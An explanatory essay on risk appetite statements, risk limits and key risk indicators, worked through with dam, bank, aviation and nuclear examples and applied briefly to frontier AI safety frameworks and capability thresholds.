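# Key risk indicators and risk appetite statements for catastrophic risk from new technologies

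## The parts of the system and how they fit together

A risk appetite statement is a document that sets out, in words and numbers, how much risk an organisation will take and of what types. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable signal that someone monitors as a proxy for a risk, such as the water level behind a dam or the share of borrowers who pay late. Banks, dam owners, aviation authorities and nuclear regulators link the two, under varying names. The statement sets the acceptable amount of risk, limits divide that amount among activities, and indicators show how close each activity is to its limit. When an indicator reaches a value chosen beforehand, someone has to act.

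Companies that build advanced AI have begun to write similar documents. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, thirteen developers promised to publish safety frameworks, joining Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already had them. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) objected in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that such frameworks mostly ignored the older literature on risk management and did not state what level of risk is too high, which is where that literature starts.

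The system starts with risk appetite and risk tolerance, which are easy to confuse. *Risk appetite* is the amount and types of risk an organisation chooses to take in pursuit of its aims. A lender, for example, accepts some bad loans because avoiding them all would mean turning away good customers. *Risk tolerance* is the level of risk that an activity must not exceed, whatever its benefits, and is best stated as the probability of a given harm per unit of time. *Risk capacity*, which is higher than both, is the most risk the organisation could bear without failing or breaking its obligations.

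### One dam, from tolerance to open gates

Suppose a town owns an earth dam with a gated spillway, and a breach would kill about 100 people downstream. To set a limit on the probability of a breach, the town could borrow figures from the US Bureau of Reclamation, which is responsible for 360 of the more hazardous dams and dikes in the western United States. The Bureau's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) set a basic threshold of 1 in 10,000 a year for the failure of any one dam. If a failure could kill more than ten people, the threshold tightens in proportion, so that probability multiplied by deaths stays at 0.001 a year. For 100 deaths, the threshold is 1 in 100,000 a year. The Bureau justifies the basic threshold by comparing it with ordinary mortality. The average US resident had a chance of about 0.009 of dying from any cause in 2019, some 90 times the threshold, so living below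 a dam that meets it adds little to a person's risk of death.

The Bureau treats these numbers as guidelines. Its engineers may argue for leaving a dam as it is for now even though its risk is above the guideline, or for working on a dam whose risk is already below it. The Bureau takes no position on how much risk society should tolerate. The imaginary town is stricter and adopts 1 in 100,000 a year as its tolerance. It would like no risk of a breach, but it also wants a full reservoir, so it sets its appetite equal to its tolerance. The council writes both into its risk appetite statement.

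A flood can destroy an earth dam, but so can seepage that carries soil out of the embankment or an earthquake that cracks it. The council therefore sets *risk limits*. A risk limit is a number that one unit, activity or type of risk may not exceed, set as a share of the organisation's overall appetite. The council gives floods half of the total, or 1 in 200,000 a year, and divides the rest among the other causes.

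To find out whether the dam keeps within the flood limit, the town's engineer needs a *risk model*, a step-by-step account of how a hazard leads to harm, with a probability or quantity at each step. The Bureau's teams first write a failure out as a story, one event after another, with the particular weak spots of the particular dam. They then multiply the probability of the first event by the probability of each later event, given that the earlier ones have happened. With invented figures, the flood story for the town's dam has three steps:

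- a flood that lifts the reservoir to the alert mark, and would lift it over the crest if the gates stayed shut: 1 in 100 a year
- the gates fail to open in time: 1 in 1,000
- water running over the crest cuts through the embankment: 1 in 2

The product is 1 in 200,000 a year, exactly the limit. This is the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after counting the safeguards. The risk is 1 in 200 a year if the gates are left out of the calculation. This is the *pre-mitigation risk*, which many documents call inherent or gross risk.

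The difference between those two numbers depends entirely on the gates, so the town has to monitor the gates as well as the water. A *key control indicator* (KCI) is a measurable signal of how well a safeguard works. Here it could be the share of test openings in which a gate sticks or opens late. If that share were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the flood risk alone would be 1 in 20,000 a year, five times the tolerance for the entire dam, and nobody could tell by looking at the reservoir.

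At a dam, the water level on the gauge is a key risk indicator. A reading is of little use until someone has chosen an *alert level*, the value of an indicator at which a set response is due. The Washington Department of Ecology's *Dam EAP Guidance* (2025), a guide to writing emergency action plans, includes a filled-in sample plan. In the sample, a Level 2 emergency starts when the water is six inches below the crest, and the owner calls 911 and tries to save the dam. Level 3 starts when the water reaches the crest, and people downstream evacuate. The figures are only examples, and each owner has to work out their own with help from an engineer or the state's dam safety office.

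Responses are also written in advance. The sample plan lists sandbags along the low stretches of the crest to prevent overtopping, and has the owner open the outlets and lower the reservoir if there is seepage or the embankment is sliding. In the imaginary town, which has a gated spillway, the operator on shift must also open the gates at six inches, without calling the council first. Washington state law requires the owner to carry out the plan.

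The risk model links the mark on the gauge to the chance of a breach. In an average year, the chance of a flood breach is 1 in 200,000. Once the water reaches the mark, the first step toward a breach has already happened, and the chance that this flood ends in one is 1 in 2,000. Without the model, six inches would be an arbitrary number. Some AI developers have had indicators with roughly this problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework at 16 percent for turning a risk tolerance into measures. The company had described benchmarks that could serve as indicators, but it had not set values that would trigger action, and the connection between the benchmarks and any risk model was unclear.

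Water near the crest is a rather late sign of trouble. *Leading indicators* move before harm occurs, and the earlier they move, the more useful they are. A flood warning from the National Weather Service, which triggers Level 1 in the Washington sample, may arrive well before the reservoir rises. *Lagging indicators*, such as a tally of flooded houses, count harm already done. *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management* (Beasley, Branson and Hancock, 2010) reserves the term "key risk indicator" for early signals. For a firm that sells on credit, it classes bad debts already written off as a measure of past performance, and the latest accounts of the firm's 25 largest customers as a risk indicator.

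A *precursor* falls between a warning and a loss. It is an event that completes part of the path to an accident without causing one. Suppose the gates jam during a flood, and the rain happens to stop when the water is an inch below the crest. No houses get wet, so a lagging indicator would record nothing, but two of the three steps to a breach were completed or nearly completed.

A *pre-mitigation threshold* is a level of hazard, measured without counting any safeguards, above which specified safeguards become compulsory. Washington State requires an emergency plan for every dam whose failure could threaten life, however well the owner maintains it. The state's sample plan is for a 19-foot-high dam with three homes in its flood path, which falls into a high hazard class. In AI, a *capability threshold* is a pre-mitigation threshold defined by something a model can do, such as helping a novice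 through the steps of making a known pathogen. Campos and colleagues pair each capability threshold with a minimum standard for the safeguards.

*Marginal risk* is the risk a product adds to a chosen baseline, such as the risk from products already on sale. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, or FERC (2016), applies the same idea to dams. A flood large enough to break a dam would drown some people even if the dam held, so FERC treats "incremental" life safety, which concerns the deaths a breach would add, separately from the risk to life without a breach. The choice of baseline matters because, if the baseline rises with every new product, each product can add very little while the total risk keeps climbing.

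### The same words in different fields

Usage varies more than these definitions suggest. The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), written for supervising large banks, uses only "risk appetite" and "risk limits" because authors give "tolerance" slightly different meanings. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Operational risk* (2026) uses "tolerance" to mean the variation a bank will accept around its risk appetite. The International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Risk Management* (2022), defines tolerance as a readiness to bear residual risk. Safety engineers use "tolerance" and "acceptance criteria" to mean a limit that a design must stay below.

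The two meanings of "tolerance" can cause confusion. A bank that has exceeded its risk appetite may still be within its tolerance in the Basel sense, which is a margin for exceeding the appetite. An AI developer that has exceeded its tolerance in the sense used by Campos and colleagues has no margin left, and must halt development if it cannot strengthen its safeguards enough.

A deeper difference concerns what counts as risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two international standards. The general standard, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can be a gain. The safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. Under the first definition, the town risks a repair bill, some lawsuits and its water supply, while under the second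 the risk is the loss of 100 lives. The paper gives the safety definition priority for advanced AI, which seems right for any technology whose worst failures would harm people outside the organisation.

### What makes a risk catastrophic and novel

The town's dam is a familiar kind of hazard. The chain is hardest to apply to hazards that could cause very large or irreversible harm but have no accident record. These hazards also tend to change quickly, and they would mostly harm people outside the organisation that takes the risk. Advanced AI and research on altered pathogens come closest to having all of these features. Particle colliders and the return of samples from Mars have some of them.

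The Bureau of Reclamation's dam guidelines set a stricter threshold for the annual chance of failure as the potential death toll rises, but the threshold stops tightening at 1 in a million, which it reaches at 1,000 deaths. Beyond that point, the Bureau reasons, money spent on making a very safe dam safer would do more good at a dam that is more likely to fail. A dam that could kill 100,000 people therefore has the same threshold as one that could kill 1,000, although the Bureau asks for extra scrutiny where a failure could kill a great many people. This is defensible for an agency with hundreds of dams and a limited budget, since even a terrible flood covers a limited area and survivors can rebuild. A pandemic has no such geographic limit, and where the harm is irreversible, there is no later chance to correct a threshold that was too loose.

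Even for dams, the accident record is limited. The Bureau bases its estimates of how many people a given flood would kill on roughly 60 case histories spread over 100 years. None of them involved the rapid flooding of a very large city, so its analysts sometimes use simulation for that case. There are no case histories of a pandemic from a deliberately altered virus or a catastrophe caused by an AI system, so the probabilities in a risk model for either have to come from expert judgement, experiments on single steps and analogy.

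Speed matters because every number in the chain can go out of date. If logging upstream doubled the frequency of dangerous floods, the town's engineer would change one figure in the model, find that the gates now had to be twice as reliable, and could expect the new answer to hold for years. AI changes too quickly for that. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI-specific risk standards predate today's general-purpose systems, and they link the lack of a stable scientific consensus to the pace of technical change. By the time a model reaches an alert level, that level can have stopped indicating the risk the company set it to detect.

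Risk capacity works less well as a basis for limits when the victims are people other than the risk-taker. A bank's capacity depends on its capital and obligations, and a bank that takes too much risk endangers its own survival. But claims from a breach would exhaust a town's treasury whether it killed 100 people or 100,000, so a limit based on the town's own capacity stops reflecting additional harm at about the point where the catastrophe starts. This is a strong reason for someone other than the risk-taker to set the tolerance. Campos and colleagues would leave it to regulators acting through democratic procedures, as in aviation. In early 2025, they found no AI developer that had stated an explicit tolerance of the kind they wanted. Companies were setting one implicitly through their choice of safeguards.

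The system of risk appetite, limits, indicators and alert levels developed in fields where losses are frequent enough to count, such as consumer lending, or where designs stay the same long enough for engineers to learn how they fail, such as dams and airliners. Which parts of the system still work when neither condition holds?

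## Risk appetite statements and limits in banks

The financial crisis that began in 2007 exposed serious weaknesses in banks' governance and risk management, as Zamil and Balan recount in *Acting under uncertainty*. Part of the response came from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that sets expectations for the supervision of large banks. One of its aims was to reduce moral hazard, the temptation to take large risks when someone else will pay for failure. In 2011 the FSB reported that few banks had a risk appetite framework that they and their supervisors could measure and act on. It published its principles for such frameworks in November 2013.

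Each bank decides how much risk to take. Under the principles, it has to work out its capacity, appetite and limits, put the appetite in writing, and track its *risk profile*, the amount of risk it is running on a given date. An example of an imaginary bank with round figures shows how these are connected.

### From capital to limits

The bank has €14 billion of common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. Its assets, weighted by risk, total €100 billion, so its capital ratio is 14 percent. Suppose regulators require at least 10 percent. If the weighted assets stay the same, every €1 billion of losses lowers the ratio by one percentage point, so the bank can lose €4 billion without breaking the requirement.

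That €4 billion is the bank's risk capacity in terms of capital. The FSB also counts liquidity, obligations to depositors and customers, and the bank's computer systems and expertise, so a bank with plenty of capital but no one who understands derivatives has little capacity to trade them.

Appetite has to fit within capacity. The board decides that the bank should lose no more than €3 billion in a severe year, the kind expected about once in a century. The remaining €1 billion of capacity is a margin in case the estimates are wrong.

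The board then divides the appetite into limits. It allows mortgage lending a loss of €2 billion in that line's own severe year, corporate lending €2 billion, and trading €1 billion. These add up to €5 billion, which looks like a mistake. The board's reasoning is that the three lines are unlikely to have their worst years together. If their losses are independent and follow a bell curve, the severe-year loss for the whole bank is the square root of the sum of the squares:

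√(2² + 2² + 1²) = √9 = 3

So the limits fit the appetite exactly, provided the losses are independent. They probably are not. Suppose a steelworks borrows from the corporate arm, its workers have mortgages with the retail arm, and the trading desk owns its bonds. If the steelworks closes, all three lines lose money. With the same correlation ρ between each pair of lines, the formula becomes

√(9 + 16ρ)

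where the 16 is twice the sum of the products of the limits, taken in pairs. The results are as follows.

| Correlation between lines | Combined loss | Capital ratio afterwards | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €3.0 billion | 11.0% | exactly at the appetite |
| 0.25 | €3.6 billion | 10.4% | over the appetite, within capacity |
| 0.5 | €4.1 billion | 9.9% | over capacity |
| 1 | €5.0 billion | 9.0% | well over capacity |

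At a correlation of 0.5, the bank can breach its capital requirement even if every business line stays within its limit. This is why the FSB tells banks to consider how risks interact within and across business lines when they set limits. The board could cut all three limits by about 27 percent to bring the combined loss back to €3 billion at that correlation. If it assumed that the worst losses would all occur at once, it would have to cut the limits by 40 percent, so that they added up to €3 billion. Either cut would reduce the bank's lending and earnings.

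Choosing which correlation to assume is hard because a bank has plenty of data from ordinary years but very little from severe ones, and correlations can be much higher than usual in a crisis. Backtesting, which compares a model's forecasts with later losses, also mostly covers ordinary conditions.

The FSB also lets a bank raise one business line's limit if the bank as a whole stays within its risk appetite, for example by transferring unused room from another line. The bank still needs to recalculate its combined risk when it does this. If the imaginary board moved €0.5 billion of its limits from mortgages to corporate lending, the limits would still add up to €5 billion, but the combined loss would rise to €3.08 billion even with no correlation, because more of the risk would be concentrated in one business line.

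A loan officer cannot observe a once-in-a-century loss, so the bank has to turn these figures into limits that people can apply. The FSB asks for limits on concentrations, such as lending to one borrower, industry or country, or against one type of collateral. It wants limits to be measurable and based on forward-looking assumptions, and it warns against setting so many that the benefit of monitoring them doesn't justify the cost.

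The risk profile then shows how much risk the bank is currently taking. Suppose this quarter's estimates of the severe-year loss are €1.6 billion for mortgages, €1.9 billion for corporate lending and €0.7 billion for trading. Each business line is under its limit. If losses in the three lines are independent, the combined estimate is about €2.6 billion, comfortably within the appetite.

### What the statement contains

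The FSB asks for a statement that everyone concerned can understand, with both numbers and words. The numbers set a maximum for each important risk and for the bank as a whole. In the imaginary bank, one line would cap losses in a severe year at €3 billion. Another might require enough cash to survive twelve months without unsecured borrowing, a stress the FSB gives as an example. The statement should also record the assumptions behind the bank's plans when the board approved them, which makes it easier to notice later if those assumptions no longer hold.

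Qualitative statements cover risks that are hard to quantify, such as money laundering, unethical conduct and damage to the bank's reputation. They should explain why the bank accepts some risks and avoids others. The FSB wants some form of boundary or indicator for these risks too. A statement such as "we do not tolerate money laundering" gives a manager little to monitor, but the bank can count every month how many accounts were opened without full identity checks.

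ECB Banking Supervision's *Risk appetite statement* is a public example from a supervisor. It covers the risk that a bank fails while supervised by the Single Supervisory Mechanism, the system of banking supervision led by the European Central Bank (ECB). It states that "a zero-failure policy is neither feasible nor desirable." In the ECB's view, a bank ought to close or merge if its managers run it unsoundly or if it cannot compete. The ECB reasons that some failures are part of healthy competition, and that a promise to prevent all of them would encourage owners and managers to take risks at other people's expense.

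This is a good qualitative statement because it names the risk, accepts some of it and explains why. But it contains no numbers, so nobody could use it to decide whether three failures in a decade would be too many, or how large a failing bank could be. A commercial bank that wrote only this would not meet the FSB's principles. Zamil and Balan, who work at the Bank for International Settlements and the ECB, point out that international standards require banks, but not their supervisors, to have risk appetite frameworks. They want supervisors to adopt them too, with indicators tied to a defined scale of appetite.

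### Peers and stress tests

The FSB allows banks to consult market benchmarks when setting limits, but says that limits should not be based strictly on comparison with peers or default to the regulatory limit. One reason not to copy a peer is that it may have more capital to absorb losses. If the imaginary bank doubled its trading loss limit to €2 billion to match a larger rival, which may have twice its capital, its combined loss would reach almost €3.5 billion, even if the three lines were independent.

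If banks copy each other's limits and each sets its own slightly above the average, the average rises without anyone having decided that more risk is acceptable. Banks that share the same limits may also end up with similar portfolios and lose money at the same time. Defaulting to the regulatory limit would put the imaginary bank's appetite at €4 billion, with no margin for error.

The FSB also expects banks to use scenarios and stress tests to find out which events could push them outside their risk appetite or capacity. A *reverse stress test* starts with a loss and looks for events that could cause it, whereas an ordinary stress test starts with an event, such as a recession, and calculates the loss. ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) reports on a reverse stress test of 110 banks. Each bank had to describe a geopolitical scenario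 that would lower its capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points, the same as a €3 billion loss at the imaginary bank. This target was severe but comparable to past falls, since the median fall was around 2.25 to 2.5 points in European banking sectors that lost capital in a given year over the past 15 to 20 years.

The scenarios varied widely. About a quarter of the banks named a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Others chose an escalation of the war in Ukraine, trade disruption between China and the United States, or tensions in the Taiwan Strait. Banks mostly expected the damage to reach them through the real economy, often as loan losses.

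Such a scenario tests the limits without anyone choosing a correlation. Suppose the strait closes and energy prices jump. Manufacturers default, some of their workers stop paying their mortgages, and markets fall. If each of the imaginary bank's three lines suffers the severe-year loss in its current risk profile, the total is 1.6 + 1.9 + 0.7 = €4.2 billion. The bank breaches its capital requirement even though no line has exceeded its limit and the earlier estimate for the whole bank was only €2.6 billion.

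Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the target. ECB Banking Supervision notes that an implausibly severe scenario could mean that a bank takes little risk, or that its models do not respond enough to bad news. The severity alone does not show which explanation is right. The ECB also asked for the scenario most relevant to each bank, which need not be the most likely, so the exercise does not give the scenario's probability. The exercise can reveal a weakness that the limits miss, but a board cannot use it to judge whether the risk is within a tolerance stated as a probability per year.

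Many banks planned similar recovery actions, which may work less well if they all take them at once. Suppose the imaginary bank expects to recover €0.5 billion by selling a loan portfolio, which would reduce its loss from €4.2 billion to €3.7 billion, back within capacity. If its competitors are selling similar loans in the same week, it might recover only €0.1 billion and still be in breach. The ECB did not let banks assume new government support, but a bank working alone still cannot easily predict what the others will do.

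### Who is responsible

Under the FSB's framework, the chief risk officer develops the risk appetite with the chief executive and the chief financial officer, and the board approves it. The chief risk officer then monitors the business lines independently, checks that the measurements are sound, and promptly reports any serious breach of a limit to the board and the chief executive. The heads of business lines must keep to their limits and may not interfere with the chief risk officer's work.

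The executives who propose the risk appetite are also responsible for the bank's growth, so the arrangement depends heavily on the board challenging them. The FSB observed that boards that approve the statement tend to understand it better than boards that only receive it. It suggests that supervisors read board minutes to check that directors did more than rubber-stamp the proposal. Boards should also make sure that pay encourages staff to stay within the appetite. For example, a head of corporate lending whose bonus depends on loan volume has a strong reason to argue for a higher limit.

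Internal auditors, who are outside the chain of command that runs the framework, check whether the bank finds and reports breaches properly, whether its methods of measuring risk work, and whether the framework influences business plans and pay. They should also consider whether they need outside experts, because their approval of a risk model means little if the model is too technical for them to judge.

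### What supervisors require in 2025 and 2026

The Basel Committee's core principles, the global minimum standards for banking supervision, also require banks to have a risk appetite framework. Supervisors in the United States and Europe have kept the idea but are loosening the rules around it.

In the United States, guidelines known as the heightened standards call for large national banks to have a written risk governance framework based on a written risk appetite statement. In December 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2025), which regulates these banks, proposed raising the asset threshold for the guidelines from $50 billion to $700 billion, as described in Mondaq's *OCC Proposes To Raise Threshold For Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards*. The number of banks covered would fall from 38 to eight, according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset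 threshold for heightened oversight*. The OCC still expects banks that would no longer be covered to manage risk robustly, and it could still apply the standards to a smaller bank that is highly complex or unusually risky. At the start of September 2026, the OCC's list of final rules (2026) did not include the change, though it did include the withdrawal, in April, of separate standards for how large banks plan their recovery from a crisis.

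Another American rule, in force since November 2026, may matter more in practice. Examiners from the OCC and FDIC can now generally demand that a bank correct something only if it has broken the law or if a practice has caused, or could reasonably be expected to cause, material financial harm. Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Redefine “Unsafe Or Unsound Practices”* (2026) explains that examiners can give only informal feedback on lesser weaknesses and cannot require a plan of action. The standards of prudent risk management have not changed, but a poorly written appetite statement at a profitable bank would probably now count as a lesser weakness.

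European supervisors are moving in a similar direction. Frank Elderson (2026), in *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision*, announced that the ECB would drop its draft guide on governance and risk culture after receiving more than 1,000 comments. A report on good practices, which will cover risk appetite frameworks, is due to replace it in early 2027. Banks will be able to comply with the law without following any of those practices if their own arrangements suit them better. A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026) notes that the European Banking Authority's new guidelines are not legally binding either, although banks must make every effort to comply with them.

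Elderson also writes that bad governance is often the earliest and most reliable sign that a bank is heading for trouble. If he is right, bad governance is a leading indicator. The American rule makes it harder for examiners to act on it, because they may have to wait until the financial harm is foreseeable. The case for the looser rules is that detailed requirements can turn risk management into paperwork and distract from the largest risks. Both concerns seem reasonable, and a supervisor with limited staff has to choose between them.

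### Whether risk appetite is a sound concept

Some risk specialists think the idea of risk appetite is confused. The risk management writer Norman Marks calls it "a flawed concept", but accepts that many organisations have to use it and should find a way to meet the regulations. *The Risk Management of Nothing* (2009), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, argues that an impoverished idea of risk appetite was part of the intellectual failure behind the financial crisis. For Power, an organisation's risk appetite emerges from a continuing process and involves values as much as measurements, which fits badly with a figure that a board sets once a year.

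For the imaginary bank, a €3 billion loss on mortgages and a €3 billion fine for laundering money would have the same effect on capital, so they count equally in a single total. But the bank's directors might accept the chance of the mortgage loss as part of the business and find the fine intolerable at any probability.

The FSB partly answers this by asking for a separate maximum for each important risk and an explanation in words. It also describes the statement as a basis for debate, which the board and auditors can use to challenge management. That is closer to Power's process than the word "appetite" suggests. Julie Dickson, then head of Canada's banking supervisor, argued when the FSB (2013) released its draft that a clearly defined appetite is critical for guiding a firm's strategic decisions. The risk researcher Terje Aven took a middle position in *On the Meaning and Use of the Risk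 Appetite Concept* (2013). He defended a role for the concept if it is suitably interpreted, and argued that some definitions of risk support it better than others.

A bank's risk appetite statement can be tested and proved wrong if it is specific, such as a maximum loss of €3 billion in a described scenario. Critics are right that a "low appetite for operational risk" is too vague for almost any event to contradict.

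It is less clear whether the frameworks make banks safer. Silicon Valley Bank failed in the banking turmoil of March 2023, more than nine years after the FSB published its principles. Zamil and Balan conclude that governance, culture and supervision were still too weak, and propose extending risk appetite frameworks to supervisors. A critic could cite the same events as a reason not to extend them. Zamil and Balan concede that culture matters a great deal. In a supervisory authority, it determines whether the risk appetite affects daily work or "remains a formal statement with limited influence" (quoted by Starling Insights). The same is probably true in a bank.

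### Losses larger than the bank

Power also complained that this style of risk management stays within the firm and neglects the connections between firms. For catastrophic risk, this is the more serious objection. The imaginary bank's shareholders can lose at most their €14 billion of equity, but the harm to depositors, other creditors and the wider economy is not capped at that amount. The FSB includes obligations to depositors in a bank's capacity, but the bank still measures its appetite mainly in capital, earnings and liquidity, which have the same limitation as the town's treasury in the dam example.

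This is manageable in banking because other institutions deal with the harm beyond the bank. Regulators set minimum capital requirements. When a large euro area bank is failing, the Single Resolution Board decides whether to manage the failure. ECB Banking Supervision recognises that a single badly managed failure could destabilise the banking system, and part of its job is to prepare for an orderly exit. It is reasonable to call some failures acceptable only when such preparations are in place.

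If a laboratory releases a dangerous virus, no agency can bring the resulting pandemic to an orderly end, as one can with a failing bank. A limit on that kind of harm therefore has to be based on how many people could die rather than on the laboratory's balance sheet.

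## Numerical limits on catastrophic accidents in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear regulators limit the probability of events that kill people, regardless of how much money the company responsible can afford to lose. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that each type of catastrophic failure will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The American nuclear regulator uses a figure of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation, though neither this figure nor the aviation one is a simple pass-or-fail threshold.

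### Where one in a billion comes from

In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority had to decide how reliable the systems on Concorde, the supersonic airliner, should be. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, the authority started from the accident rate at the time, which it put at about one severe accident per million flight hours. It estimated that roughly 10 percent of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a ceiling of one severe accident per 10 million flight hours for all system failures together.

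That ceiling was hard to use. An engineer working on the hydraulics could not tell whether the aircraft met it until colleagues had analysed every other system and someone had added up the results. When the authority carried the Concorde standard over into its general rules, it therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 *failure conditions* that could be catastrophic, such as losing all control of the elevators. It gave each an equal share:

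10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, writes that regulators "arbitrarily" assumed the figure of one hundred in the European version. The assumption made the work manageable because each team could check its own system against a fixed number.

These shares are risk limits like those the imaginary bank's board set for its business lines, but they are safer to add up. The chance that at least one of 100 failures occurs cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, however closely they are correlated. If there are 100 failure conditions, as assumed, and each meets its limit, the total stays within one per 10 million hours. If there are 300, the total could be three times as high.

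The authority started from the existing accident rate and did not work out how many deaths passengers ought to accept. The FAA adopted the figures in 1982 mainly to stop the growing number of critical systems from making catastrophic accidents more likely. It keeps them today because aircraft designed under them have proved acceptably safe in service, which is a much better reason to trust the one-in-a-billion figure than the original arithmetic.

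The FAA calls a failure that meets the limit "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. If 1,000 airliners of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total, and a failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 9 percent chance of ever occurring. But 100 such conditions would cause nine accidents on average. Real designs do better if most of their failure conditions are well below the limit, and the FAA warns that its figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

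### The current rules for aircraft

The FAA revised its rule on system safety in August 2024. It sorts failure conditions by severity and allows the worse ones less often.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
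| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same categories and probabilities. The 2024 revision removed an old difference by adding the "hazardous" category to the American rule. EASA also plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

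Besides the numerical limit, both the American rule and the British standard it grew out of prohibit designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A bolt that breaks once in 10 billion hours would meet the numerical limit, but if the aircraft would crash without it, the designer normally has to add a second means of holding the part. The FAA makes narrow exceptions, for instance where a failure is so physically implausible that no experienced person would expect it, but it does not let applicants use probabilities to argue that a failure is unforeseeable.

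Most of the calculation therefore concerns combinations of failures. Suppose an aircraft has two control channels, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours, and it can fly on either. The chance of losing both within the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, well below the limit, but only if the failures are independent. If a burst pipe could disable both channels, the FAA counts the burst as a single failure, and the design breaks the rule.

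Hidden failures also make losing both channels more likely. If the second channel is a standby that mechanics check every 1,000 hours, there is about a 1 in 100 chance just before a check that it has already failed unnoticed. The chance of losing both channels in the next hour is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the limit. To get back to one in a billion, mechanics would have to check the standby every ten hours, or the designer could add a sensor that reports the failure at once. The FAA prefers the sensor, and tells designers to eliminate hidden failures where practical before relying on inspections.

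The figures are also approximate. For a catastrophic condition, the FAA can accept a result up to three times the limit, since data on component failures are rarely precise. A result below the limit is not sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### The American nuclear safety goals

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public but does not define it. For two decades, American regulators relied on cautious assumptions and several layers of safeguards, without calculating how much risk remained. The first method for calculating the risk of a water-cooled reactor came in 1975. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, official inquiries pressed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain how safe a reactor should be. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the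 debate, two public workshops, and two-year trial that led to the final policy in August 1986.

The policy has two goals in words. People living near a plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health. The risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. Two numerical objectives support the goals:

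- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

Later industry guidance for advanced reactors, which the NRC endorsed, converts these percentages into annual risks of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer. These figures imply annual background risks of 1 in 2,000 for fatal accidents and 1 in 500 for fatal cancer.

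The Commission chose 0.1 percent because it expected that people would have no special concern about living near a plant if the added risk was that small. Many industry commenters had preferred 1 percent. The Commission also wrote that a risk above 0.1 percent would not necessarily be significant, so the figure is a cautious judgement of how much added risk would not worry people living nearby.

### From deaths to damaged cores

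It is hard to design a pump to meet a limit on cancer deaths. Engineers would have to estimate how a pump failure affects the melting of the fuel, the containment building, the spread of radioactive material by wind, the evacuation and the health of people downwind, and each step adds uncertainty. The NRC therefore uses working limits on the frequency of two earlier events in this chain. *Core damage frequency*, the rate of accidents that seriously damage the fuel, should be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. *Large early release frequency*, the rate of accidents in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate, should be below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

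The limits form a simple risk model. If the core melts once in 10,000 years and the containment fails early in one in ten of those accidents, a large early release happens once in 100,000 years. The objective for prompt death is 5 in 10 million per year, so the release limit meets it if a release gives the average person within a mile at most a 1 in 20 chance of prompt death. NRC staff estimated from existing risk studies that a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year would meet the objective without being too strict.

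An earlier attempt to set a working limit failed. The 1986 policy proposed a limit of 1 in a million per reactor-year on any "large release" but did not say how large. Staff spent years looking for a definition. In 1993 they concluded that, at that frequency, any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to support, and the Commission let them stop. Translating the country's tolerance for nuclear risk into this working limit could have tightened it a hundredfold or more without anyone deciding to.

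"Limit" is a little too strong a word for all these figures. In 1990 the Commission decided that calculations of reactor risk were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. A plant gets its licence by complying with ordinary regulations, and the NRC uses the goals to judge whether those regulations are adequate for plants in general. The working limits affect individual plants when their owners propose changes. In guidance drafted in 1997, staff wrote that a plant with a core damage frequency above 1 in 10,000 should propose only changes that lower the figure or leave it the same. The NRC also uses the figures, along with costs, to decide whether to require new safeguards at existing plants.

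If each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one core damage accident per century on average. Vendors of new designs have aimed for a chance ten times lower. In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission praised that target but declined to make it a requirement.

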